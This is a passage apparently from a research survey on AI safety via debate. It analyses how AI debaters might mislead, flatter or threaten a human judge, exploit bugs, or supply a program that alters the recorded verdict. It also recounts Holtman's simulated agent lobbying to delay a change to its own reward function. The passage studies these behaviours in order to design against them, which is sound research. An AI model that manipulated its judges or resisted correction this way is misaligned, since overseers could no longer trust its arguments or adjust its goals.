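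A correct argument can be too long for the judge to check. Alice argues in two hundred steps, from processing times, postal schedules and entry rules, that the traveller can't get to Bali. Every step is correct. The judge gives up after thirty and rules for her. The judge now believes something true, so Alice hasn't deceived the judge about the answer. She may have deceived the judge about the checking, if she led the judge to think that thirty steps were enough to verify the argument. The verdict is also less reliable than it looks, because the same judge might have accepted an equally long argument that the traveller can get to Bali, with a mistake at step 140. If Bob had made that argument in good faith, the judge would have reached a false conclusion without any deception. Preventing deception is therefore not enough to make debate give correct answers.

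Bob appeals to the judge's vanity by saying that someone with such refined taste will surely prefer Bali. The judge is pleased and rules for him, without changing their mind about the passport. Bob hasn't caused a false belief about the question, though he may have caused one about what he thinks of the judge's taste. Most people would call this manipulation. It fits Pfeffer and Gal's pattern only if the modeller draws an arrow from the statement to the judge's utility and the compliment makes ruling for Bob more pleasant than ruling for Alice. A compliment that pleased the judge equally under either ruling would give them no reason to choose Bali.

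In all four cases the speaker has an instrumental control incentive on J, as long as some other available statement would have been less likely to win. The cases differ in what the judge comes to believe, what the speaker knows, and how the judge gets from the statement to a ruling, but the published graph has no variables for these.

### Separating beliefs from feelings

A finer graph can represent some of these differences. Let B be the judge's beliefs about the question and F the judge's feelings towards the debater. A statement can affect the verdict through A → B → J or A → F → J. Evidence acts mainly through B and flattery mainly through F. The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on both, but a designer can try to remove the one on F.

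*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a method for doing this, but doesn't apply it to debate. The paper calls part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. In debate, the delicate part could be the judge's feelings, since nobody can write down how warmly a judge ought to feel towards a debater. It can't be the judge's beliefs about the question, because debaters have to be free to change them.

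A path-specific objective rewards an agent only for effects that don't go through the delicate part. For debate it would work like this:

1. The designer picks a default statement, such as a plain announcement of the debater's answer.
2. The designer estimates what the judge's feelings would have been after the default statement.
3. The designer works out how the judge would have ruled with those feelings and with the beliefs that the actual statement produces.
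4. The debater's reward depends on that hypothetical ruling.

The debater then gains nothing by changing F. The calculation also removes the indirect benefits of flattery, such as making the judge more willing to believe what the debater says next.

Suppose Bob can state a relevant fact, flatter the judge, or tell a lie, and Alice cannot reply.

| Bob's statement | Chance of winning under the ordinary reward | Chance of winning with feelings held at the default |
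|---|---|---|
| Relevant fact | 55% | 55% |
| Flattery | 60% | 40% |
| Lie | 70% | 70% |

Flattery does better than the fact under the ordinary reward and worse under the path-specific objective. The lie does best under both, because it wins by changing the judge's beliefs about the question, as the honest argument does. Dividing B into beliefs about passports, beaches and so on wouldn't help, since statements about each can be true or false. To reward true beliefs and penalise false ones, the designer would have to compare B with W, but a designer who could observe W during training would have little need for debate.

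Training with a path-specific objective also leaves some problems involving the judge's feelings unsolved. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants an ice cream. A long path earns a reward of 1, and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still in the way. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path. Similarly, a debater trained not to flatter the judge might still take advantage of a good mood that it didn't cause.

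Their second experiment simulates an article recommender. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to harm it. They describe proving stability as an open challenge. A judge's feelings may not be stable in this sense, since a debater who learns to explain things clearly and confidently may also become more likeable.

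Measuring the right effect in a real person is harder still. Farquhar and colleagues draw on a theorem about when experiments can identify an action's effect along selected paths. Experiments can't do this if the action affects a variable that influences the outcome through both a path the objective keeps and a path it removes. In the debate graph, the judge's beliefs (B) would be such a variable if they also affect the judge's feelings (F). Learning that the passport may be late could make the judge both doubt Bali and feel annoyed with Bob. The objective keeps B → J and removes B → F → J, so to observe the required ruling, an experimenter would need a judge who had learned about the delay but felt as if they hadn't. This problem is hard to avoid in a longer debate, because what the judge believes after one statement can affect how they feel by the next.

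If beliefs didn't affect feelings, experiments could in principle identify the effect of a single statement. The experimenter would still have to measure a judge's beliefs and feelings separately, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states can be hard to observe. They note that designers can calculate these effects in simulation. Developers could run a model of the human judge many times on edited debates. But they would have to decide which parts of the model correspond to beliefs and which to feelings, and hope the same division holds for people.

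### Two agents with the same diagram

Even a finer graph doesn't show how strongly each variable affects the next. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, faced this problem when comparing a safe agent with an unsafe one. In his simulation, an agent runs a car factory and earns more reward for petrol cars than for electric ones. People later decide to change its reward function to favour electric cars, but the agent can spend some of its resources on lobbying to delay the change.

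Holtman's baseline agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and when its lobbying power was high enough, the change never happened. His safer agent, which never lobbied in this simulation, had an extra term in its reward that exactly compensated it for any utility lost through the change. Holtman drew a causal influence diagram of the safer agent and found that the same diagram "also perfectly models" the baseline agent. The extra term changes how the agent's reward is calculated, but it doesn't add or remove an arrow in the diagram.

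In a second simulation, people who saw the factory still making petrol cars after the change would eventually disable its equipment. The safer agent now lobbied too, but only when its lobbying power was neither very low nor very high, which nobody could have predicted from the arrows in the causal diagram alone.

A debate designer faces the same limit, because telling the judge to rule against any debater caught in a falsehood changes only J's probabilities. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results don't help compare the strength of different incentives. In debate, the important comparison is between what a debater gains by telling the truth and what it gains by misleading the judge.

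The designer also can't simply add a penalty for manipulation. Holtman argues that it isn't tractable to define a loophole-free direct measure of unwanted manipulation, and that an agent with enough to gain would look for the loopholes. Debate instead gives the opponent a reason to point out a lie, an omission or flattery. Whether that is enough depends on how the judge responds.

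## Ways to represent a fallible judge

A judge may choose the wrong debater because of carelessness, prejudice, or a threat, or because the judge misreads why a debater mentioned one fact and not another. These mistakes affect the debaters differently even when they are equally common, because a debater gains only from mistakes that it can predict or cause. A model of debate therefore has to represent how the judge makes mistakes as well as how often.

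### Random mistakes

The simplest approach keeps the judgment J as a chance node and adds a fixed error rate. Suppose a question has two possible answers. When the debaters disagree, the judge picks the wrong answer with probability e, whatever they say. When they agree, each wins half the time.

When the judge errs with probability e, a debater whose opponent answers correctly wins half the time by agreeing and with probability e by giving the wrong answer. If the opponent answers wrongly, the debater wins with probability 1 − e by answering correctly and half the time by agreeing. Either way, answering correctly raises its chance of winning by 1/2 − e, so it is a dominant strategy if e is below 1/2. Even a judge who is wrong 30% of the time therefore gets correct answers from both debaters, though the errors make the reward noisier and may slow training.

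This model suits a judge who is tired or occasionally misreads a sentence. Extra judges also help. If three independent judges are each wrong 30% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 21.6% of the time.

But the model doesn't show any connection between the judge's mistakes and the content of the debate. In the coin game, J was also a chance node, but the judge's bias towards heads was enough to make both debaters ignore how the coin had landed. Adding judges with the same bias wouldn't have helped, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. The distinction between random and systematic errors also matters for the human-judgment oracle, which some theoretical work uses as a black-box model of the judge.

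### A wrong starting belief

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey describe an unbiased judge who starts with the correct prior probabilities for the possible states of the world, updates them by Bayes' rule on each piece of evidence, and then uses the result to form a belief about the answer. They suggest modeling a biased judge by making the prior wrong and leaving the other steps unchanged.

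They leave this extension for future work, but their analysis of independent evidence shows how to do the arithmetic. Each argument multiplies the judge's odds on an answer by some factor, so on a logarithmic scale the arguments add up:

log(final odds) = log(prior odds) + strength of argument 1 + strength of argument 2 + …

Suppose the judge starts with odds of 9 to 1 against the correct answer, each honest argument doubles the odds for that answer, and the other side has no arguments.

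| Honest arguments heard | Odds on the correct answer | Probability the judge gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |

The judge needs four unanswered arguments to change sides. If the rules allow only three, an honest debater loses even when nobody rebuts its arguments. Both debaters should then give the wrong answer, since each wins half the time that way and would always lose by switching to the right one. Both should also give the wrong answer if the judge picks the winner at random in proportion to their own beliefs, because a debater who switched would win only 47% of the time.

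Counterarguments make the honest debater's task harder. If each honest argument doubles the odds and the opponent can answer it with a misleading one that multiplies them by 2/3, each exchange multiplies the odds by 4/3, and the honest debater needs eight exchanges. If each misleading argument halves the odds, the honest debater never makes progress. No amount of evidence will persuade a judge who starts certain that the correct answer is false.

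Giving the judge a wrong prior captures prejudices that debaters can predict and exploit. Because Kovařík and Carey's prior covers whole states of the world, the judge can also be wrong about how strongly one fact bears on another. But the judge still updates perfectly, so the model leaves out fallacies such as counting the same point as new evidence each time it is reworded.

In Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, debaters reveal facts one at a time, and the judge ignores the possibility that they chose those facts strategically. If Bob talks about Bali's beaches and never mentions passports, the judge considers what he said about the beaches without asking why he left passports out.

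### Threats, bribes and bugs

Kovařík and Carey warn that real debates may reward strategies that a simplified model leaves out. A debater might exploit a bug in the software that runs the debate, or a similar flaw in the judge's thinking. It might also bribe or threaten the judge, which works even if the debater can't follow through, as long as the judge believes it can.

A modeller can represent a threat by adding it to the statements debaters can make and choosing suitable probabilities for J. Suppose the correct answer normally beats a wrong one 80% of the time, but a debater who threatens the judge beats one who doesn't 95% of the time, whichever answers they defend. If both threaten the judge, each wins half the time. Threatening is then a dominant strategy, because it raises a debater's chance of winning from at most 80% to 95% against an opponent who makes no threat, and from 5% to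 50% against one who does. Once both debaters make threats, neither has any reason to answer correctly. More debating time would help an honest debater overcome a judge's prejudice, but here it would only give the debaters more opportunities to threaten the judge.

A judge's checks can also create weaknesses. Kovařík and Carey use the word "experiment" for anything the judge does to learn about the world, such as comparing two restaurants' menus. They suggest representing a dangerous experiment as one that can bypass the debate and set the debaters' rewards and the error in the answer. For instance, a judge might verify a calculation by running a program that a debater supplied, and the program might alter the recorded verdict.

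"AI Safety via Debate" mentions one safeguard, which is to let the judge ignore suspicious debates. Another is to hold a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly, though the paper notes that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

The main difficulty with this representation is that the modeller can include only the exploits they already know. Debaters may discover others during training, because training rewards any statement that wins.

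### The judge as part of the rules

Kovařík and Carey recommend treating the judge as a fixed part of the game. A judge with random errors, a wrong prior or exploitable responses can still be modelled this way. Their judge parameter determines the debaters' payoffs, which answers and arguments are legal, when the debate ends and which experiment takes place. It doesn't affect the state of the world or the language available to the debaters.

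Their reason is that a designer often leaves part of the rules to the judge. Software can stop a debater from repeating the same words, but a judge has to decide whether a sentence merely rephrases an old point. A judge may also have to end the debate once nobody is saying anything relevant. For the debaters, these decisions are part of the rules. Kovařík and Carey call this view useful but hardly argue for it.

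Treating the judge as fixed also keeps the mathematics simple, because debate is then a zero-sum game between two players. A judge with their own aims would be a third player, and the game might no longer be zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey also allow for a judge who asks questions, but they model this judge as a chance player with a fixed strategy.

### A judge who reasons about the debaters

By contrast, economists who study persuasion usually model the receiver (the equivalent of the judge) as a player who wants to make the right decision and has beliefs about why the other players show or withhold evidence.

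Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the information is verifiable: a party can name a set of possibilities instead of a single one, but the set must include the true one, so the party can withhold information but can't lie (as described in *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals*, 2021).

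In a variation on the holiday debate, a passport takes between two and six weeks and the trip is five weeks away. Bob wants the judge to choose Bali and knows the passport will take six weeks. He truthfully says that it takes "between two and six weeks".

An unsophisticated judge might assume the middle of the range, four weeks, and choose Bali. A sceptical judge would choose Alaska, reasoning that Bob would have ruled out six weeks if he could. Bob can't gain by being vague with this judge, so the judge doesn't need a second debater. But the judge has to know what Bob wants and which fact matters.

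With Alice in the debate, the judge needs to know much less. Alice wants the opposite decision and can prove that the passport takes exactly six weeks. Once she does, even the unsophisticated judge chooses correctly. This works because both debaters know the relevant fact and can prove it, and one of them always gains by doing so.

Milgrom and Roberts reach similar conclusions in general. A sophisticated decision maker who is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed one, competition isn't generally enough. But competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, the decision maker needs both competition and scepticism.

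Two debaters with zero-sum rewards have opposed interests by design. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives a simple argument for why this helps. If each player can reveal everything, each can guarantee itself at least its payoff under full revelation. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that in any equilibrium.

In AI debate, the harder condition to meet is that debaters can prove what they know. In a 1994 model by Hyun Song Shin, each party receives each piece of evidence only with some probability, and in one equilibrium both report only the evidence that favours them. The judge then can't treat a party's silence as an admission, because that party may have no evidence.

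*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) has a more encouraging result for speakers who can prove only some of their claims. Surprisingly little proof is necessary if the listener knows that the speakers' preferences conflict. The listener can believe one speaker unless another refutes the claim. This resembles the hope behind AI debate that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but it works only if the opponent has a refutation that the judge can recognise.

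Other models allow senders to lie but reduce their payoff when they do. In *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), two equally informed senders with conflicting interests report to a decision maker. If the loss is large enough to deter misreporting, the decision maker can always choose correctly. With smaller losses, some equilibria convey only part of the information, and senders sometimes succeed in misleading. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds that competition can restrain one source while giving the other a reason to misreport.

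### When the judge can't hear everything

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) studies a listener with limited time. Five equally important facts each support one of two debaters, and the correct decision is the one that at least three facts support. The debaters know all the facts and the listener knows none. Debaters can't lie or reveal facts that hurt their own case, and the listener hears only two facts in total.

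If each debater reveals one fact, a listener who only counts them has no basis for a decision. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes across the 32 possible combinations of facts. The best rule makes four mistakes if a single debater reveals two facts, five if the debaters speak simultaneously, and three if one speaks and the other replies.

Under their best rule for a reply, debater 2 can defeat fact 1 only with fact 2, and fact 3 only with fact 4. Answering fact 1 with fact 3 amounts to admitting that fact 2 supports debater 1. A listener who reasons this way gives debater 1 a 75% chance of being right, although each side has shown one fact. If debater 2 had answered with fact 2, the chance would be 20%.

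A human judge might draw conclusions from what a debater leaves out, even if a model assumes that the judge weighs only what the debaters say. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how best to answer an expert report that one television channel had the better programmes on Tuesday. The students could cite an equally good report in favour of the other channel for either Wednesday or Thursday, and about 69% thought Wednesday was the stronger reply. This may be because someone who skips Wednesday appears to concede it.

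Glazer and Rubinstein analyse the listener both as a fixed rule and as a player. Their best fixed rule makes three mistakes. The same rule can also arise in equilibrium when the listener chooses a response after hearing the arguments, but that game has other equilibria, including one they consider particularly natural, which makes seven mistakes. This is a reason for designers to commit the judge to a rule in advance, as Kovařík and Carey's approach allows. The fixed rule does well here because it already accounts for why a debater might omit a fact.

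Under another rule, the listener makes no mistakes. Debater 1 names three facts that it claims support its side, and debater 2 wins by showing that one of them doesn't. If debater 1 has three supporting facts, it can name them safely. Otherwise, any list it gives will contain an error. The listener needs to check only one fact. This rule is close to AI safety via debate, but it depends on debater 2 always being able to find and prove the error.

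Treating the judge as a player captures how the judge can be suspicious, draw inferences from silence and respond to the debaters' policies. But it tends to hide the mistakes of a judge who is careless, frightened or unable to work out what the other players would do, because the usual analysis assumes that all players reason correctly in equilibrium.

### What to tell the judge

A rule is useful only if a human judge can follow it, but limiting the judge to simple rules can lead to more mistakes. In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, the five facts concern cities, and the rule may refer only to whether a city is in the Far East. The best rule for a debate with one argument and one reply then leads to seven mistakes instead of three.

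A related objection to AI safety via debate is that its success depends heavily on the instructions given to the judge. Even if lies are easier to refute than to tell, debaters will learn to refute them only if the judge rewards refutations. The instructions have to work early in training, when both debaters argue badly, as well as at the end.

Suppose the judge can add only two numbers and the question is the sum of eight numbers. The honest debater should give a subtotal for each half. If the opponent disputes one, the honest debater should split that half into two pairs and give a subtotal for each. The judge can then add the pair they disagree about.

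An instruction to choose the more plausible answer may not produce this behaviour. A judge who distrusts both debaters sees several unsupported subtotals and can check only one pair of numbers, which isn't enough to establish the whole sum. A judge who trusts the first debater may dismiss the other's objections as probable lies. Catching an opponent in a lie may not win the debate either, since the lie doesn't prove that the other answer is correct.

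Telling the judge to count every unanswered claim as true gives the last speaker an unfair advantage. If the judge is instead told to rule against the first debater caught in a falsehood, the safest strategy may be to say very little, because each subtotal a debater states gives the opponent another claim to attack.

One reply is to define the judge's instructions recursively. When the debaters disagree about a subtotal, the judge decides only that dispute, in a debate one step shorter. If nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that its speaker could have defended it in the remaining time. A debater that justifies its answer therefore beats one that neither justifies its own answer nor challenges its opponent's.

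This gives debaters a reason to divide the sum, but the judge's assumption will be false early in training. Even later, if neither debater makes a challenge, the judge can conclude only that neither expects to gain much from one. It is still an open question how confidently a judge can infer that a claim is true from a debater's ability to defend it for a given number of steps.

If one debater answers first, the judge may presume that the second is lying, because the first could have taken the correct answer. Simultaneous answers avoid this, and trainers can sample new answers when both are the same. But two copies of one system may agree on almost every question, including ones they get wrong, which leaves little to train on. Trainers could encourage varied answers early on, conceal who answered first, or assign each debater a side on multiple-choice questions.

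### How debaters adapt to the judge's rule

Any change in the instructions also changes which arguments win. Hammond and colleagues represent such dependencies with mechanised games, which add a mechanism node for each variable. The mechanism node contains the probabilities for a chance node or the policy for a decision node. An arrow between mechanism nodes shows that one policy may depend on another policy or on the game's probabilities.

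Let Θ_J be the rule that assigns probabilities to verdicts based on what the judge sees, and let Π₁ and Π₂ be the debaters' policies. Arrows run from Θ_J to Π₁ and Π₂ because each debater takes the judge's rule into account when choosing its policy. Arrows also run both ways between Π₁ and Π₂. If the judge is a player, a policy Π_J replaces Θ_J, and arrows also run from Π₁ and Π₂ to Π_J.

An invented example shows how this affects measurements of the judge's accuracy. A designer assigns the correct answer to one debater and the wrong answer to the other. The second debater can either tell a plain lie or support the lie with an invented source. The designer then instructs the judge to check sources, which leaves the judge less time to think about other claims.

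| Strategy for the wrong answer | Wins without source checks | Wins with source checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | 20% | 25% |
| Lie with an invented source | 30% | 5% |

Before the designer changes the judge's instructions, a well-trained debater invents sources, and the judge is wrong 30% of the time. If the designer tests the new instructions on the same debater, the error rate falls to 5%. But once the debater has trained against the new judge, it tells plain lies instead and wins 25% of the time. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the test was a post-policy intervention, while retraining shows the effect of a pre-policy one.

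The same judge's error rate can also change with the debater's skill. Without source checks, a debater that had never learned to invent sources would win only 20% of the time, so a test with that debater would underestimate how often a more skilled one could mislead the judge.

If the judge is a player, they may notice that invented sources have disappeared and stop checking for them, which makes inventing sources worthwhile again. The judge can avoid this cycle by checking sources in a random third of debates. Each kind of lie then wins about 21.7% of the time, less often than the debater could win against a judge who always or never checks.

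## Which equilibrium a model of debate assumes

A debater's best policy may depend on its opponent's policy, even when the model specifies how the judge rules. To predict how the debaters will behave, the modeller also has to choose an equilibrium concept, which defines when a pair of policies is stable. Papers on debate use several such concepts, and honesty can be stable under one but not another.

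### Four definitions

The probability that debater 1 wins when the debaters follow policies π₁ and π₂ is u₁(π₁, π₂). Debater 2 wins with probability u₂ = 1 − u₁. A star marks an equilibrium policy.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing only its own policy:

u₁(π₁*, π₂*) ≥ u₁(π₁, π₂*) for every π₁, and u₂(π₁*, π₂*) ≥ u₂(π₁*, π₂) for every π₂

In a Nash equilibrium, each debater does as well as it can against its opponent's strategy, but it may still have foolish plans for situations that never arise.

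A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such plans because it requires the policies to be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that forms a complete game in itself. Hammond and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots. The first moves quickly or slowly, and the second sees this and decides whether to patrol for breakages. In one Nash equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second would patrol whatever the first did. Subgame perfection rules this plan out because a slow robot breaks nothing, so patrolling would lower the second robot's payoff from 6 to 5. It would also rule out a debater's policy that has no good answer to a lie merely because the opponent never tells that lie.

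In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a policy, and the other (the follower) learns the policy and responds to it. Let b(π₁) be a best response by debater 2 to π₁. The leader's policy then satisfies

u₁(π₁*, b(π₁*)) ≥ u₁(π₁, b(π₁)) for every π₁

"First" here means choosing a policy first, not speaking first. The leader needs a policy that does well against an opponent who knows it, while the follower only has to beat that one policy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses this concept for a protocol in which a prover, Alice, leads and her opponent, Bob, follows. If Alice always answers correctly, she wins against any Bob, however much computing power he has, so she can safely commit to her policy. The method for constructing a Bob who beats a dishonest Alice requires her policy to be fixed first.

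A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative against every opponent:

u₁(π₁*, π₂) ≥ u₁(π₁, π₂) for every π₁ and every π₂

A debater with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict its opponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) claims that in another protocol, following the rules honestly and correctly is dominant for both debaters. It contrasts this with the prover-estimator guarantee, under which Bob has a winning response to any dishonest Alice, but the response may depend on her strategy in a complicated way. Bob might then have to find a new response each time Alice changed her strategy.

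### Why a zero-sum debate has one value

The job market had three kinds of equilibrium, and the worker's expected utility ranged from 3.5 to 5. This can't happen in a finite zero-sum game, where every Nash equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff. Suppose (π₁, π₂) and (σ₁, σ₂) are both equilibria. Then

u₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ u₁(σ₁, π₂) ≥ u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

The first inequality holds because debater 1 can't gain by leaving the first equilibrium. The second holds because debater 2 can't gain by leaving the second equilibrium, so replacing σ₂ with π₂ can't reduce debater 1's chance of winning. Repeating the argument with the equilibria swapped gives the opposite inequality, so the two payoffs are equal, and this common payoff is the value of the game.

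A debate with a limited number of turns and a finite set of possible statements is a finite game, so it has a value as long as it has an equilibrium. This value measures winning, and if the rules treat the debaters alike, it is 1/2 whether both tell the truth or both lie. To learn whether a debate favours the truth, an analyst has to look at what happens after the debaters have given different answers.

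### Memory and the existence of an equilibrium

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed policies. A player with a mixed policy picks a complete plan at random before the game and then follows it. Agents in influence diagrams usually have behavioural policies, which randomise separately at each decision, and Nash's theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in these.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of matching pennies that has no equilibrium in behavioural policies, even though it is zero-sum and has only two players. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, but he forgets what he submitted, and he loses if his two moves disagree. With a mixed policy,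 he could toss a coin once and plan to make the same choice both times. With a behavioural policy, he has to randomise each move separately, and two fair tosses disagree half the time. If he avoids this by always choosing heads, Alice can exploit him.

Hammond and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists if all agents have perfect recall. An agent with perfect recall remembers its earlier decisions and everything it knew when it made them, so all of these have information links to its later decisions. A weaker condition, sufficient recall, is also enough, and requires that each agent's own decision rules don't depend on one another in a circle.

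Neither paper applies these results to debate. A debater that can read the whole transcript remembers everything it said, but if its private notes disappear between turns, it may not remember what it was planning, which can put it in Bob's position. A debater that sees only its opponent's latest statement might not know whether it has already spoken. Fox and colleagues call this absent-mindedness and show that it can also prevent an equilibrium in behavioural policies from existing.

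At the other extreme, debaters who take turns and share all their information play a game of perfect information. Such a game has a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Debaters who speak simultaneously may have to randomise.

### When a transcript splits into subgames

In a game tree, a subgame consists of a position and everything that can follow it, provided that no player would confuse a position inside the subgame with one outside it. If debaters take turns and have no private information, every partial transcript starts a subgame. If they speak simultaneously, a subgame can start between rounds but not between two speeches in the same round. Private information can leave the whole game as the only subgame, because a debater who lacks the information never knows exactly which position the game has reached.

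An influence diagram sometimes shows subgames that the game tree doesn't. Hammond and colleagues change the job market example so that the firm cares whether a worker has a degree but not whether the worker is lazy. The firm still can't observe laziness, so the tree has no smaller subgames. But laziness no longer matters to the firm's decision, so the diagram has three smaller subgames that an analyst can solve separately.

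The same reasoning applies to a debate in which debater 1 knows the correct answer, W, and debater 2 doesn't. If W has no arrow to the judgment J, debater 2's best reply depends only on the question and what debater 1 has said, so an analyst can study the reply on its own. If W does affect J, debater 2 has to consider what debater 1's statement reveals about W. This depends on debater 1's policy, so the analyst has to solve for both policies together.

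### An invented game with two stages

The following game and its numbers are invented. The example starts after one debater has given the right answer and the other the wrong one. The debater with the wrong answer argues for it either plainly or misleadingly. At the same time, the debater with the right answer decides whether to restate its case or prepare a rebuttal. The table gives the probability that the right answer wins.

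| Argument for the wrong answer | Opponent restates its case | Opponent rebuts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Misleading | 0.4 | r |

Rebutting a plain argument does slightly worse than restating because it wastes some time. The number r measures how well a rebuttal works against a misleading argument.

First let r = 0.9, so that rebuttals work very well. If the debater with the wrong answer misleads with probability q, the right answer wins with probability 0.8 − 0.4q when its defender restates and 0.7 + 0.2q when its defender rebuts. These are equal at q = 1/6. The defender rebuts with probability 2/3, which makes plain and misleading arguments equally good for its opponent. The right answer then wins 73.3% of the time.

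Although a rebuttal beats a misleading argument nine times out of ten, the debater with the wrong answer still makes a misleading argument one time in six. If it never did, its opponent would have no reason to prepare a rebuttal, and misleading arguments would then win 60% of the time. Even if rebuttals always worked (r = 1), the debater with the wrong answer would make a misleading argument one time in seven.

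The result also depends on timing. Suppose the defender of the right answer hears the argument before responding and can tell whether it is misleading. The defender will restate after a plain argument and rebut a misleading one, so its opponent does best to argue plainly, and the right answer wins 80% of the time. If the defender instead has to commit openly to one response, it will choose to rebut. Its opponent then argues plainly, and the right answer wins 70% of the time. If one debater can commit first to a set of probabilities and the other learns only those probabilities, the right answer again wins 73.3% of the time, whichever debater goes first.

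When r = 0.45, a misleading argument for the wrong answer wins 60% of the time against restating and 55% against a rebuttal, while a plain one wins only 20% or 30%, so misleading is the dominant strategy. The opponent's best response is to rebut, and the right answer then wins 45% of the time.

We can add an earlier stage in which the debaters choose their answers simultaneously. If they choose the same answer, each wins half the time. If they choose different answers, they play the game above. The next table gives a debater's chance of winning if both play the second stage optimally.

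| Debater's answer | Opponent's answer | r = 0.9 | r = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong | Right | 26.7% | 55% |
| Right | Wrong | 73.3% | 45% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50% | 50% |

At r = 0.9, both debaters choose the right answer, because it does better whichever answer the opponent chooses. At r = 0.45, both choose the wrong answer for the same reason. Their choice switches at r = 0.5. Just below that point, a judge who heard the two answers debated would still choose the right one almost half the time, but the debaters never offer it. The causal graph is the same in each case, and only the probabilities attached to J differ.

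The game also shows that subgame perfection restricts what debaters would do in stages they never reach. At r = 0.9, the debaters always agree, so they never reach the second stage. A Nash equilibrium then places no restriction on how a debater would argue for a wrong answer. It requires only that a debater with the right answer would rebut with probability at least 1/5, since otherwise an opponent could gain by giving the wrong answer and misleading the judge. Subgame perfection sets the probability of misleading at 1/6 and the probability of rebutting at 2/3. This is relevant to the worry that honest debaters will forget how to rebut lies. Their probability of rebutting could fall from 2/3 to 1/5 without affecting any result, but if it fell further, an opponent would gain by lying.

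### The claim about all Nash equilibria

Irving and colleagues hope that, if their central claim is true, both debaters will tell the truth convincingly in every Nash equilibrium, but they don't prove this. They refer to Nash equilibria instead of optimal play partly because they also consider debates with simultaneous turns. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that their paper mentions the zero-sum aspect of the game without formalising or analysing it. The objection is fair for the claim about equilibria with human judges, but a little harsh overall, since Irving and colleagues state the rules and prove a result about optimal play before an idealised judge.

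The claim needs at least these premises:

1. The debaters know the right answer or can work it out.
2. When their answers differ, the right one wins more than half the time, even against the most effective misleading argument. A refutation must therefore exist, fit within the remaining turns and persuade the judge.
3. No other tactic, such as threatening the judge, wins more often than telling the truth.
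4. Dishonesty is never merely as good as honesty. If the two were equally good, some equilibria could include lies.
5. The advantage of honesty extends to every statement a debater makes, including its arguments for an answer it knows is wrong.

The central claim doesn't guarantee the second premise. Refuting a lie could take much less skill than inventing one, and the refutation could still fail to convince the judge. At r = 0.45, for instance, rebutting is the best response to a misleading argument, but it doesn't win often enough to make the correct answer worth choosing.

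The fourth premise is needed because the claim is about *all* equilibria. In the coin game, when the judge looks with probability exactly 2/7, honesty and dishonesty are both equilibria. So a proof that an honest equilibrium exists would establish less than Irving and colleagues hope for.

### Honest answers and honest arguments

A debater gives an honest answer if it believes the answer is correct. It makes an honest argument if it isn't trying to give the judge a false belief. The two-stage game rewards honest answers at r = 0.9, but it doesn't always reward honest arguments. If the designers assign one debater the wrong answer, that debater will mislead the judge one time in six. If the debaters choose their own answers, both choose the right one, so neither has a reason to mislead the judge.

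A debater told to defend the wrong answer can also do so with accurate facts, without omitting anything that would change the judge's mind. A debater with the right answer might use a short, false argument because the true one is too long for the judge to follow.

Honest answers may be enough if people use only the trained system's answers, but people who also rely on its explanations need its arguments to be honest too. A theorem about honest answers doesn't automatically apply to honest arguments, or vice versa.

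A related ambiguity came up in an online discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post on why debate might work. The post supposes that Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, but that no surviving evidence could show it. "Fish" is then the true answer, yet no argument supports it. One commenter, Rohin, agreed that debate wouldn't produce this answer and suggested that the honest reply was that the question can't be answered with the information available. On that view, the best a debate can offer is the answer the available evidence justifies, which may differ from W.

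### Whether the debaters' scores should sum to zero

The post's main proposal was to abandon zero-sum scoring. It assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. Since a defeater is an argument too, a bad defeater has a defeater of its own. The debate runs as follows:

1. One debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns responding.
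2. After each response, the judge decides whether it appears to defeat the previous statement, on the assumption that nothing will defeat the response itself.
3. A successful response earns its speaker 1 point and costs the opponent 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets nothing.
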